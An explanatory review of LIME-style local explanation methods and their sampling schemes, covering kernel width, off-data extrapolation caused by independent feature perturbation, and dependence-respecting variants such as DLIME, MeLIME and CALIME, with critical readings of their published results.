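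The main tests used 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and ten random seeds per photograph. At σ = 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while both GLIME variants gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. The results were similar for the two image models, ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer. GLIME-Binomial was also more stable than LIME on 100 film reviews.

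GLIME-Binomial's high agreement between runs at σ = 0.25 is probably an artefact of how the software orders tied coefficients. With 50 regions and 1,024 samples, the chance that even one region is hidden in any of the samples is only about 0.6%. Nearly every run would therefore consist of 1,024 copies of the original picture, which contain no information about which region matters. At σ = 0.5, where GLIME-Binomial does hide some regions, its Jaccard index falls to 0.77.

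In a small study, ten participants also rated GLIME's explanations higher than LIME's. For correct predictions, they rated how well the explanations matched their intuition on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.96 for LIME and 3.37 for GLIME. For incorrect predictions, they rated how much the explanations helped them understand the error, and the averages were 2.33 and 3.42. These ratings show which explanations people found more convincing or useful, but an explanation can match a person's intuition without accurately describing the model.

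### Sampling around the instance

GLIME-Gauss changes what LIME estimates. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the instance and weights every sample equally. It needs no reference picture to fill hidden regions, so its explanation can't depend on the choice of one. With raw features and no penalty, its coefficients are average slopes, as Agarwal and colleagues showed, and *GLIME* proves that it matches an existing method called SmoothGrad.

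GLIME-Gauss measures how the output responds to small disturbances, while GLIME-Binomial measures how it changes when parts of the picture disappear. Their explanations can therefore disagree without either being wrong, and GLIME-Gauss's higher Jaccard scores at the wider settings do not make it a better way of computing LIME's original explanation.

The noise level σ differs from the radius of the region explained. In GLIME's tests, the surrogate usually fitted best at a radius larger than σ. This is expected with many features, because noise of size σ in each of d features moves the instance a total distance of about σ√d.

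LEMON, a method from 2023, lets the user set the radius directly. As *Beyond Linear Surrogates* describes it, the sampler works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction, with all directions equally likely.
2. Choose a distance r up to a maximum r_max, with probability proportional to K(r) · r^(d−1), where K is the kernel.
3. Move from the instance by that distance in that direction.
4. Query the model, and fit a linear surrogate with all samples weighted equally.

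The factor r^(d−1) accounts for the larger amount of space at greater distances. With a flat kernel, the samples fill the ball evenly. With a Gaussian kernel, they follow a normal distribution around the instance, cut off at r_max. LEMON is then close to GLIME-Gauss, apart from the cut-off.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* proposes HF-LIME, which keeps LEMON's sampler but replaces the linear surrogate with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). MARS builds a function from hinges such as max(0, x − t), which is flat up to t and then rises, so the surrogate can bend. The tests covered five datasets with 9 to 32 features, three types of model and six kernel widths. The score was the root mean square error (RMSE) between the surrogate and the model on 50,000 new samples around the instance.

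On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. These are the results for the breast-cancer data, which had the most features:

| Model | Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.1 | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Random forest | 4.24 (default) | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Neural network | 0.1 | 0.219 | 0.115 | 0.085 |
| Neural network | 4.24 (default) | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
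| Naive Bayes | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Naive Bayes | 4.24 (default) | 0.513 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Testing explanations on fresh samples is clearly better than relying on LIME's own R². The rows for a width of 0.1 are good evidence for local sampling, because LIME's weighted samples and LEMON's samples are meant to cover almost the same small region at that width. LIME does worse there because it has few useful samples.

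The rows for the default width are harder to interpret. LIME multiplies the kernel by the spread of the data, so its weighted samples never spread wider than the data. LEMON uses only the kernel, and at a width of 4.24 it typically moves every standardised feature by about four standard deviations. The test samples come from the same wide distribution, so the test favours LEMON and HF-LIME and barely measures how well a surrogate fits near the instance. The Naive Bayes scores are probably near-perfect because the model's output is almost constant that far from the data, and any surrogate trained there can reproduce it.

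A better-fitting surrogate also doesn't guarantee a better explanation. HF-LIME gets a feature's attribution by combining the coefficients of all the hinges that use it. If it simply adds them, the result can be badly wrong. For example, MARS can write the straight line x − t as

max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x).

The line has a slope of 1 everywhere, but the two coefficients, +1 and −1, add up to 0, so the feature would appear to have no effect even though the RMSE would be perfect. Reporting the slope of the fitted function at the instance would be safer. The study also measured stability by how much RMSE varied between instances, so it does not show whether repeated explanations of the same instance agree.

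### Sampling at the decision boundary

If a loan model rejects an applicant by a wide margin, all the samples close to that applicant may be rejections too. They show how the score varies nearby, but not what separates rejection from approval. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples along the nearest part of the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one class to the other.

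ABLE first creates 150 neighbours by adding noise to the instance, with a maximum distance of 0.2. The noise almost always exceeds this limit before ABLE shortens it, so nearly all the neighbours are exactly 0.2 away from the instance. From each one, ABLE runs an adversarial attack, a search for a small change that flips the model's answer. It then attacks the result to flip the answer back. This gives two points close to the decision boundary, one on each side. A logistic regression fitted to the 300 points provides the explanation.

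Khadka and colleagues tested four types of attack on six datasets with 6 to 54 features. They trained three neural networks on each dataset, explained 100 instances per dataset, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. They measured fidelity as the R² on held-out points, and stability as the Jaccard index between the top five features before and after a small change to the instance.

| Method | Average R² | Average Jaccard index |
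|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| ABLE, one-step gradient attack (FGSM) | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| ABLE, repeated gradient attack (PGD) | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE, attack by queries only (HopSkipJump) | 0.831 | 0.901 |

The difference was largest on Covertype, the dataset with the most features (54). For one of the Covertype networks, LIME had an R² of 0.026 and a Jaccard index of 0.311, while ABLE with the one-step attack had 0.961 and 1.000.

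The R² scores are not directly comparable, because Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE was tested on how well it matched the model within a distance of 0.2, and LIME over a much wider area. The stability scores are a fairer comparison, and the average gain in stability is modest. GLIME was slightly more stable than the query-only version of ABLE.

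That version is also the only one of the three in the table that works on a black box, since FGSM and PGD need the model's gradients. It took 2.1 to 4.1 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for LIME. The one-step version took 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. Khadka and colleagues say it needs only 300 queries, but that figure counts the points used to fit the surrogate and appears to leave out the gradient calculations used to find them.

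The explanation also differs from LIME's because the boundary can be far from the instance, and the features that matter there may not be the ones that change the score near the instance. It is therefore more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what would lead to approval than to someone who wants to know why the score is 0.12 instead of 0.15.

### Keeping what holds across neighbourhoods

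*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) introduced LINEX, which compares the explanations from several sets of samples and combines them conservatively. LINEX fits a linear surrogate to each set in turn, limiting the size of each surrogate's coefficients, and sums the surrogates to produce the final explanation.

Dhurandhar and colleagues proved that, for two sets with independent features and loose enough limits, LINEX reports zero when a feature's two least-squares coefficients have opposite signs and the smaller coefficient when they have the same sign. With an odd number of sets, it reports the median.

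They illustrated this with a function of two features that bends sharply in one direction and rises gently in the other. They drew one set of samples with a variance of 0.5 and the other with a variance of 2:

| Feature | Small neighbourhood | Large neighbourhood | Both pooled | LINEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharply bending | −0.033 | +0.084 | +0.029 | 0 |
| Gently rising | +0.098 | +0.102 | +0.095 | +0.093 |

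Pooling the samples, as LIME would, gives the first feature a small positive effect that holds in only one of the neighbourhoods. LINEX sets that effect to zero. This is sensible if someone plans to act on the explanation, but the zero can mean either that the model ignores the feature or that the feature has strong effects in opposite directions.

In the main experiments, the two sets were resamples of the same perturbed samples, so LINEX was mostly filtering out sampling noise, not comparing different radii. On the iris flower dataset, which has four features, the average difference between the explanations of neighbouring flowers fell from 0.319 with LIME to 0.044 with LINEX. Averaging LIME over the two sets reduced it only to 0.143, so part of the improvement came from LINEX's rule.

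The gains were smaller on a medical spending dataset with 32 features. The difference between neighbours fell from 0.005 to 0.003, and the signs agreed no more often than with LIME. The surrogate's average error fell from 0.158 to 0.130. Dhurandhar and colleagues used the same number of queries as LIME, but the calculation took about 2.5 times as long.

They also tried LINEX on a financial company's fraud model. Experts found that the attributions, and especially their signs, made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices. The paper gives no corresponding count for LIME, but reports that LIME often gave the wrong sign for a measure of country risk.

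Caution can be a drawback near a decision boundary, where a sharp change may be what the user needs to know. Dhurandhar and colleagues found six clothing images where removing the 15% of pixels that LINEX ranked highest did not change the predicted class, but removing those chosen by a competing method did. They describe such cases as rare. *Is this the Right Neighborhood?* raises the more general objection that a stable explanation may not accurately represent the model around the input.

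### Choosing the radius

All of these methods require someone to choose the neighbourhood's size, either directly or through a setting such as OptiLIME's R² floor. When a model bends sharply, the correct answer depends on the radius. For x³ − x at x = 0, a straight line fitted to evenly spread samples between −r and r has a slope of 3r²/5 − 1, which is −0.99 for a radius of 0.1 and +1.40 for a radius of 2. Each slope is the best linear description of the model over its own range. The right radius depends on the user's question, so a search can't determine it without that information. For example, a loan applicant who could realistically change his or her income by $5,000 needs an answer for changes of about that size.

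A radius that works for one dataset may be unsuitable for another. If samples fill a ball of radius r evenly, the standard deviation of each feature is r/√(d + 2), where d is the number of features. With a radius of 1, that is 0.41 for four features and 0.10 for 100. It is therefore easier to choose how far each feature should move and work out the radius from that.

Running the explanation at several scales would show which effects depend on the scale. With LIME's original sampler, this needs no extra queries, but narrow kernels will leave too few useful samples when there are many features. Methods that sample locally avoid this shortage, though they usually need new queries for each radius.

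## How perturbing features independently distorts explanations

The kernel width changes only the weights of LIME's samples. LIME draws each feature's value separately, so many samples combine values that rarely or never occur together. Training does little to control the model's outputs for such samples, yet LIME fits the surrogate to those outputs as if the samples were real data.

### What the sampler leaves out

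Suppose that a quarter of loan applicants are under 29 and a quarter have been in their current job for more than nine years. Default LIME picks the age bin and the job-tenure bin separately, so one sample in 16, or about 310 of the 5,000, combines the youngest age bin with the longest tenure bin. Very few real applicants under 29 have spent more than nine years in the same job.

Even with binning turned off, LIME draws each numerical column from its own normal distribution. According to LIME's documentation, it draws each categorical column by how often each category appears in the training data. The samples therefore don't preserve how columns vary together. In *LIME and Sampling*, Gruber finds the same approach in the Python and R packages and calls the result a "total loss of the covariance structure".

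Some of the rows created by perturbing features independently are impossible. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column would produce pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

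These two papers are mainly about permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a dataset, leaves the other columns unchanged, and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. LIME redraws every column at once, so it breaks all the relations between columns.

The number of relations grows quickly. Four columns form 6 pairs, and 100 columns form 4,950. Even if only a few pairs are strongly related, a sample has to get all of them right to look like a real row. Suppose the columns come in pairs with a correlation of 0.95, each column has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a row counts as plausible if the two values in every pair differ by no more than 1. Without binning, and before weighting, the shares are:

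| Features | Plausible real rows | Plausible LIME samples | Expected number in 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 52% | 2,600 |
| 10 | 99.2% | 3.8% | 191 |
| 20 | 98.4% | 0.15% | 7 |
| 100 | 92.5% | effectively none | 0 |

If LIME shuffled only one column, about half of the rows would still be plausible with 100 features.

### Why the model's output there can be arbitrary

Training reduces a model's errors on real rows. Where there are no real rows, the output depends on how that type of model happens to extend the patterns it learned, and testing on more real data will not reveal a problem there.

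Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with two features that had a correlation of 0.9. The outcome depended only on the first feature, plus a little noise. They trained 100 random forests on 200 points each. Where there were data, the forests' average prediction depended almost entirely on the first feature. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the average prediction depended on both. A tree has no training points there, so it returns the average outcome of points from one end of the data or the other, depending on which features it split on.

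By contrast, the outputs of 100 neural networks trained on the same kind of data differed much more at points away from the data. Networks that agree on real rows can therefore give different outputs for the same artificial row, and LIME may explain them differently.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved a result that might seem to rule this out. If two models never differ by more than δ, their long-run LIME coefficients differ by a total distance of at most

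δ · √(d(9d + 4p²)) · e^(1/(2ν²)) / (p − 1).

With 10 features, quartile bins and the default width, this is about 14δ. But δ is the largest difference between the two models anywhere in the full range of the bins, including corners with no real data. Two models can agree on almost every real row and still have a δ so large that the bound is useless. Amoukou and Brunel make the more general point that a model isn't guaranteed to behave the same way on LIME's samples as on the observed data. If it doesn't, its explanations can be misleading.

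### A two-feature example

Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal features with a correlation of 0.95, and let the model be

f(x) = x₁ + 10 · max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 1).

The second term is zero unless x₂ exceeds x₁ by more than 1. In the real data, the difference x₂ − x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.32, so this happens in about 0.08% of rows. In all other rows, the model's output is exactly x₁. Anyone who looked only at predictions on real data would conclude that x₁ has an effect of 1 and x₂ has none.

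Now explain the prediction at the mean, (0, 0), without binning and with equal weights. Independent sampling raises the standard deviation of x₂ − x₁ from 0.32 to 1.41, and the second term is then active in 24% of samples. Where it is inactive, the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. Where it is active, they are −9 and +10. With normally distributed samples, the surrogate's coefficients are the model's average slopes (by Stein's lemma), so they are

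β₁ = 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × (−9) = −1.40

β₂ = 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 10 = +2.40.

The explanation gives x₁ the wrong sign and ranks x₂ first. If the samples had the true correlation of 0.95, the same calculation would give 0.99 and 0.01.

More samples would not correct this. With 5,000 samples, the standard error of β₁ is about 0.08, so repeated runs would consistently give x₁ a negative coefficient. A simpler model that always outputs x₁ would get a very different explanation, with coefficients of 1 and 0, even though the two models make nearly the same predictions on real data (their mean squared difference is only about 0.001).

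The two coefficients add up to 1. If both features rise by the same amount, as they usually do in the real data, the surrogate's output rises as much as the model's. The surrogate can therefore follow the main trend in the data while dividing the effect wrongly between the features.

One warning sign is the low R² of 0.38, although other features that the surrogate fits well could raise it. Another is that the surrogate predicts about 2.0 at the instance, where the model's output is 0. LIME's *verbose* option prints the surrogate's prediction, so a user can compare the two. A gap this large shows that something is wrong, but a close match would not prove that the coefficients are right.

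The error also occurs with default binning. For an instance slightly above the mean on both features, the coefficients are about −1.6 for x₁ and −0.6 for x₂ if the weights are equal and values within each bin follow the original normal distribution. A model that always outputs x₁ would get +0.43 and 0. These coefficients differ in size from the unbinned ones because they compare bins, but x₁ again has the wrong sign.

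The example is deliberately extreme, because the model rises steeply outside the data. Replacing the 10 in the formula with k gives unbinned coefficients of 1 − 0.24k for x₁ and 0.24k for x₂. With k = 1, these are 0.76 and 0.24, which still gives x₂ too much credit but ranks the features correctly. The coefficient of x₁ becomes negative only when k is above about 4.2. The size of the error therefore depends on how the model behaves in the empty regions as well as on how many samples land there.

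### How a wide kernel makes it worse

Tabular LIME suffers from extrapolation at its default kernel width, which grows with the number of features. Hooker and Mentch write that LIME avoids this problem because it approximates the model's slope close to points in the data. Their claim would hold for a sufficiently narrow kernel with enough samples.

The next table shows results for the two-feature model at the same instance under different settings. In the row with 100 features, the model ignores the other 98. The third column shows the share of the total weight on samples where x₂ exceeds x₁ by more than 1. All figures are for unlimited samples, with no binning and no ridge penalty.

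| Sampling | Kernel width | Weight where x₂ > x₁ + 1 | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True correlation | Equal weights | 0.08% | +0.99 | +0.01 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.2% | +0.98 | +0.02 |
| Independent, 2 features | 1.06 (default) | 17% | −0.66 | +1.66 |
| Independent, 100 features | 7.5 (default) | 24% | −1.38 | +2.38 |
| Independent | Equal weights | 24% | −1.40 | +2.40 |

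The kernel removes some of the distortion at the default width for two features, but almost none with 100 features, because the wider kernel gives off-data samples nearly as much weight as the other samples. The extra columns don't affect the model, but they roughly double the error in the sign and size of x₁'s coefficient, measured from zero.

A kernel width of 0.25 nearly solves the problem when there are two features. The effective sample size would be about 570 out of 5,000, and the ridge penalty would shrink the coefficients by only about 5%. With ten features, the effective sample size at this width is below one, so the user has to choose between a kernel that gives weight to off-data inputs and one that leaves too few samples to fit the surrogate.

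If a method instead samples near the instance by adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each feature, the coefficients are again 0.98 and 0.02, however many other features there are. But the noise has to be small compared with the narrowest spread of the data. For a given x₁, the standard deviation of x₂ in the real data is 0.31 when the correlation is 0.95 and 0.14 when it is 0.99. More closely related features therefore require smaller noise, and the explanation may then cover too small a region to answer the user's question.

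### What independent sampling gets right

Independent sampling has advantages, and for some models it causes no distortion. In an additive model, the terms for the other features cancel out of each coefficient because LIME samples the features independently. Age therefore cannot affect the coefficient for years in the job, even if the two are strongly correlated in the training data.

Feature combinations that don't occur in the data also do little harm when the model is additive. Each term depends on a single feature, and LIME samples that feature's values from a range the training data cover, so each term's input stays within that range even when the row as a whole is impossible.

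Independent sampling also gives features that the model does not use a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this for any bounded model, additive or not, and for any kernel width, with unlimited samples and no ridge penalty. The proof depends on independence. Suppose the model uses s of the d features, and let G be the average of the model's output times the part of the weight that comes from those s features. Each unused feature multiplies the average by the same factor c, the average weight factor for one feature, so

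E(w f(x)) = c^(d−s) · G.

If the average includes only samples that match the instance on an unused feature j, the factor c for that feature becomes 1/p, where p is the number of bins:

E(w z_j f(x)) = c^(d−s−1) · G / p.

The numerator of LIME's long-run coefficient is p²c² times the second average minus pc times the first. Both terms equal p · c^(d−s+1) · G, so they cancel and the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a model that was trained on wine data and did not use the last six features. The coefficients of those six features were zero apart from sampling noise.

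If the sampled columns were correlated, the average would not split into separate factors. Samples that matched the instance on the unused feature would also tend to have particular values on features the model uses, so the unused feature could get a non-zero coefficient.

This guarantee covers only features that the model doesn't use anywhere. In the two-feature example, the model does use x₂, though almost entirely in a region without real data, so the coefficient of +2.40 is consistent with the theorem. A feature that the model uses only in another part of the data can also get a non-zero coefficient, as Amoukou and Brunel showed with independent features.

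The effects of uncorrelated features are also easier to separate. If x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together, the samples contain little information about which one the model responds to. With a correlation of 0.95 and the same residual variation, each coefficient of a two-feature surrogate would have a standard error about 3.2 times as large as with uncorrelated features, so reaching the same precision would take about ten times as many samples.

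To separate the effects of two closely related features, LIME has to query the model on inputs where they differ, which are rare in the real data. Whether to use such inputs depends partly on whether the explanation should describe the model or the data. The queries reveal each term's effect if the model is additive, but they may mostly reveal how the model extrapolates if it has interactions.

### Evidence from permutation studies

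The clearest experiments on extrapolation concern permutation importance, not LIME. Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features between 0 and 1 and an outcome equal to their weighted sum plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features were independent except the first two, whose correlation the researchers could change. They trained models on 2,000 rows, repeated the simulation 50 times, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

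When the features were uncorrelated, the random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the random forests and neural networks ranked the first two features above the three others with the same coefficient, and often above the one with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models still ranked all the features correctly. The error therefore occurred only with both correlated features and a flexible model, which is consistent with the argument that additive models avoid it.

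More data helped when the correlation was weak. In another test, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of the first two features to 0.8, so these features should have ranked below the three with a coefficient of 1. When the correlation was strong, the first two features ranked too high on average even with 5,000 rows.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the main test with their own models, again using 2,000 rows and 50 repetitions. At a correlation of 0.9, shuffling inflated the importance of the first two features for the random forest, but not for the neural network, whose results stayed close to the linear model's. The neural network's R² on new data was about 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the forest. The network may have learned a function close enough to the true weighted sum to extrapolate well. Flexible models therefore extrapolate badly in some cases but not all.

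The same researchers found a much larger effect in the Boston Housing dataset, which has 506 rows and 13 features. One of their models, a linear regression that also included the products of pairs of features, predicted house values well, with a test R² of about 0.92. They measured importance as the increase in squared error after shuffling a column. For ZN, the share of land zoned for large residential lots, the increase was about 220, although the variance of the house values was only 84. When they allowed only replacement values that were plausible given the other columns, the increase for ZN fell to about 0.72. For the crime rate, it fell from about 95 to 0.65.

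Only part of this fall corrects extrapolation error. Restricted shuffling measures only what a feature adds to the information in the other columns, so it gives correlated features lower scores even when the model is exactly right. In the ten-feature simulation, the correct importance of each of the first two features falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. The amount of correction also depends on how the replacement values are restricted, and a second method left ZN's importance at 54. But an increase in error of more than two and a half times the variance of house values shows that the model was making extreme predictions for the shuffled rows.

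Borgonovo and colleagues also used SHAP to explain single predictions of this regression, a task closer to LIME's than permutation importance is. SHAP divides a prediction among the features and, like LIME, feeds the model artificial combinations of values. For one house worth $8,800, the model predicted $6,000, but SHAP attributed +$448,000 to the property-tax rate. Some of the artificial inputs behind that figure had predictions of around −$1 million. The explanation for a real house can therefore be absurd even when the model predicts real houses well.

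The random forest trained on the same data was much less affected. A forest averages prices from its training data, so it can't predict a price outside their range. Products of features have no such limit, and an unusual combination of values can make them very large.

This may explain why Gruber did not encounter the problem in his own work. He warned that unrealistic samples near the instance could spoil an explanation even if the surrogate fitted them well. He attributed the problem's absence to the models, most of which behaved smoothly where data were sparse. His tests on real data relied mainly on random forests.

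Gruber also tested whether explanations become less stable as the number of features grows. He started with two features from the Boston Housing data, trained a random forest, and explained ten random rows ten times each. He repeated this procedure as he added features one at a time, then ran the same test on a bicycle-hire dataset. The average variation in the coefficients showed no clear trend, and he concluded that users need not worry about having a large number of features.

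The result agrees with the standard-error formula for LIME, which does not include the number of features. But Gruber measured only how much the coefficients varied between runs. In the two-feature example, every run would give nearly the same wrong answer, so his test could not have detected this kind of error.

### A study of heart attacks

Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, examined LIME and SHAP on medical data with collinear (strongly correlated) features. They trained four models (a decision tree, logistic regression, gradient boosting and a support vector machine) to predict who had had a heart attack, using ten features of 1,500 people from UK Biobank, a large health study. They kept 20% of the people for testing and found that the four models were about equally accurate.

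For one person, LIME's explanations disagreed about which way several features pointed:

| Feature | Towards a heart attack | Away from a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol consumption | Logistic regression, support vector machine | Decision tree, gradient boosting |
| Body mass index | Gradient boosting | The other three models |
| Neighbourhood deprivation | Gradient boosting | The other three models |

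SHAP's rankings for the whole dataset also differed between models. Body mass index came last for the decision tree and logistic regression, seventh for the support vector machine and third for gradient boosting.

Salih and colleagues conclude that both the choice of model and collinearity strongly affect LIME and SHAP. Their results support the first claim but not the second, because all four models used the same data, so collinearity did not vary. The models may have learned different relationships, in which case their explanations should differ. This is especially likely when features are correlated, since one model may rely on body mass index and another on waist-to-hip ratio and be equally accurate. The LIME comparison also covers only one person.

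Their second example, with 22 features describing 500 airline passengers, does not settle the question either, because they used only SHAP and again compared four models on data with fixed correlations. To isolate the effect of LIME's sampler, researchers would have to keep the model and instance fixed and change only whether the samples preserve the correlations.

Salih and colleagues also identify a problem with how people read the coefficients. Without binning, a coefficient describes the effect of changing one feature by one unit while the others stay the same. For body mass index, that means weight changes relative to height while waist-to-hip ratio and cholesterol stay fixed, which few patients will experience. So even a coefficient that describes the model correctly may be a poor guide to what would happen if a patient lost weight.

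## Sampling that respects dependence between features

Independent sampling can give the model unrealistic inputs, so researchers have tried to draw samples that look like real data, using training rows, learned generators, causal graphs, groups of adjacent image regions and inpainting. These surrogates usually fit their own samples better than LIME's surrogates fit theirs, but the explanations are not always more stable, and correlated samples make it harder to tell which of two related features the model uses.

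### Reusing training rows

The simplest way to avoid impossible rows is not to invent any. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, replaced LIME's artificial samples with rows from the training data:

1. Treat each training row as its own cluster, and keep merging the two most similar clusters until only one is left.
2. Go back to the point where the gap between successive merges was largest. For the datasets they used, this left two clusters.
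3. Find the training row nearest to the instance and take its whole cluster.
4. Fit a linear regression to the rows in that cluster.

DLIME was compared with LIME on breast-cancer and liver data with 11 features each and hepatitis data with 20, using a random forest and a neural network. Each method explained one random patient ten times for each of the six combinations of dataset and model. The average Jaccard distance between runs (one minus the Jaccard index) was between 9% and 58% for LIME and always 0 for DLIME. DLIME has no random step, so it would score 0 even if its explanations were wrong.

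DLIME can also have too little data. Only 80 hepatitis patients had complete records, and 64 of them were in the training set. Two clusters would average 32 rows each, and the regression has to estimate up to 20 coefficients from one cluster. With 20 features and 32 rows, R² would be about 0.65 even if the outputs were pure noise. The clusters are also not very local, since each contains half of the training patients on average.

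In *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (2021), Zafar and Khan also measured accuracy by comparing explanations with the coefficients of a logistic regression on six public and six synthetic datasets. Either DLIME or a version of it with a tree-based surrogate matched or beat LIME on almost all of them, although LIME was clearly better on one synthetic dataset. But a logistic regression has the same coefficients for every instance, so this test can't penalise a method for giving very different patients the same explanation.

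Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019) also object, in *ALIME*, that a model may have partly memorised its training rows, in which case its outputs for those rows do not show how it treats new inputs.

### Learning to generate realistic samples

A generator can produce as many samples as the user wants. Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, offer four:

- **Density sampling** picks a random training row within a chosen radius of the instance and adds a little normally distributed noise.
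- **Density sampling after compression** does the same on a few principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and then converts the result back to the original features.
- **A variational autoencoder**, a neural network that learns to compress data into a short code and reconstruct it, changes the instance's code slightly and decodes the result.
- **Word replacement** swaps a random word for one that appears in similar contexts.

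MeLIME draws samples in batches and stops when both the explanation and the surrogate's error have settled down.

The main demonstration uses points along a spiral in two dimensions. A neural network predicts the length of the spiral up to each point, with an R² of 0.999. At the point (0, 8), the spiral runs almost horizontally, so Botari and colleagues expected x₁ to matter most. MeLIME gave x₁ the most importance, while LIME gave high importance to x₂. They attribute LIME's result to samples that fall between the turns of the spiral, where there are no data.

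However, LIME's answer may describe the network correctly. The spiral's length is about 32 at the instance and about 2 where the previous turn crosses the vertical axis, at a height of about 1.6. Any continuous model that fits both turns must rise by an average of about 4.8 per unit of x₂ between them. Along the spiral, the length changes by only about 1 per unit of x₁. MeLIME describes how the network behaves for points that follow the data, while LIME also describes how it behaves in the gap between the turns.

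The other evidence is limited to a few examples. For one iris flower, described by four features, the surrogate's prediction differed from the model's by about 0.12 with LIME and at most 0.04 with MeLIME. Botari and colleagues also explained predictions for a handwritten digit and a film review, but did not compare the results numerically with LIME's. Even the learned samples were sometimes unrealistic, as in an altered review that praised "elegant technology for wonderful masses".

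### Following cause and effect

A 24-year-old loan applicant has only finished high school. LIME may create a 24-year-old with a doctorate, and could then report that education was the main reason for the rejection. This is the motivating example of Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*. Their method, CALIME, estimates which features cause which others and uses the result to generate samples:

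1. Run a causal discovery algorithm on real data to obtain a graph, for example with an arrow from age to education.
2. Fit a distribution to each feature that has no causes in the graph.
3. For every other feature, train a regression that predicts it from its causes.
4. For each sample, redraw some of the features without causes, then recalculate the features that depend on them.
5. Weight the samples by distance and fit a lasso regression, as in the original LIME.

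Because the recalculation as described adds no noise, education can then change only when age does. This rules out the implausible applicant, but the model also never receives two applicants of the same age with different educations, unless education has other causes. If education rises steadily with age, the surrogate may have almost no information to separate their effects.

Cinquini and Guidotti tested random forests and neural networks on five datasets. The table shows the four on which they compared CALIME with other methods. Distance is the average distance from a sample to the nearest real row, so lower is better.

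| Dataset | Features | R², LIME | R², CALIME | Distance, LIME | Distance, CALIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 4 | 0.657 | 0.661 | 0.188 | 0.085 |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.489 | 0.683 | 0.234 | 0.092 |
| Image segments | 19 | 0.398 | 0.453 | 0.608 | 0.487 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.650 | 0.726 | 0.340 | 0.298 |

CALIME brought the samples more than 50% closer to real data on the two smaller datasets, but only 20% closer on the dataset with 19 features and 12% closer on the one with 30. Four datasets are too few to establish a trend, and the distance measure is questionable because DLIME, which uses only real rows, scored worse than LIME on three of the four. A LIME variant that draws its samples from a generative adversarial network, another kind of learned generator, had a slightly lower R² than CALIME on every dataset.

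CALIME's explanations of neighbouring instances were more consistent than LIME's when the explanations used more than four features, but not when they used fewer.

Khadka and colleagues, however, later included CALIME in their tests of ABLE and found it less stable than LIME for all 18 neural networks. The top five features before and after a small change to the instance had an average Jaccard index of 0.435 for CALIME and 0.878 for LIME. CALIME's average R² was higher, at 0.612 compared with 0.502 for LIME.

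This comparison is partly unfair, because CALIME works only with continuous features and most of the datasets contained categories that Khadka and colleagues had converted to numbers. The breast-cancer data are a fairer test because all 30 features are continuous. On those data, CALIME's surrogate fitted its own samples much better than LIME's did (average R² of 0.89 against 0.38), but its list of important features was far less reliable (average Jaccard index of 0.29 against 0.93).

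CALIME took 52 to 65 seconds per explanation in these tests, hundreds of times as long as LIME. The discovery algorithm also assumes that no hidden factor influences two features at once. In loan data, family wealth could easily influence both education and income without appearing in the table.

### Keeping neighbouring image regions together

Neighbouring regions of a photograph often belong to the same object, but LIME chooses at random whether to hide each region, independently of the others. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2020) proposed MPS-LIME in *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation*. Their method treats the regions as points on a graph and links those that touch. Each sample shows a single region, two touching regions or three regions that all touch each other, and hides the rest.

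MPS-LIME and LIME were compared on six photographs classified by Google's Inception network. R² was between 0.89 and 0.99 for MPS-LIME and between 0.35 and 0.74 for LIME. On the original picture, the MPS-LIME surrogate's prediction was off by at most 0.015, and LIME's by 0.08 to 0.72. MPS-LIME also took about half as long because it uses fewer samples. It lists every allowed group of regions instead of sampling at random, and a picture with 50 regions has at most 336 of these groups.

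But a picture made of touching regions can still be unrealistic. With 50 regions, every sample hides at least 47, and LIME's default kernel would give such a picture a weight of about 0.01. The surrogate therefore describes how the network responds to isolated fragments, which may differ from how it responds when one part of the full picture is hidden. The R² scores also cannot be compared, because each method was scored on its own samples.

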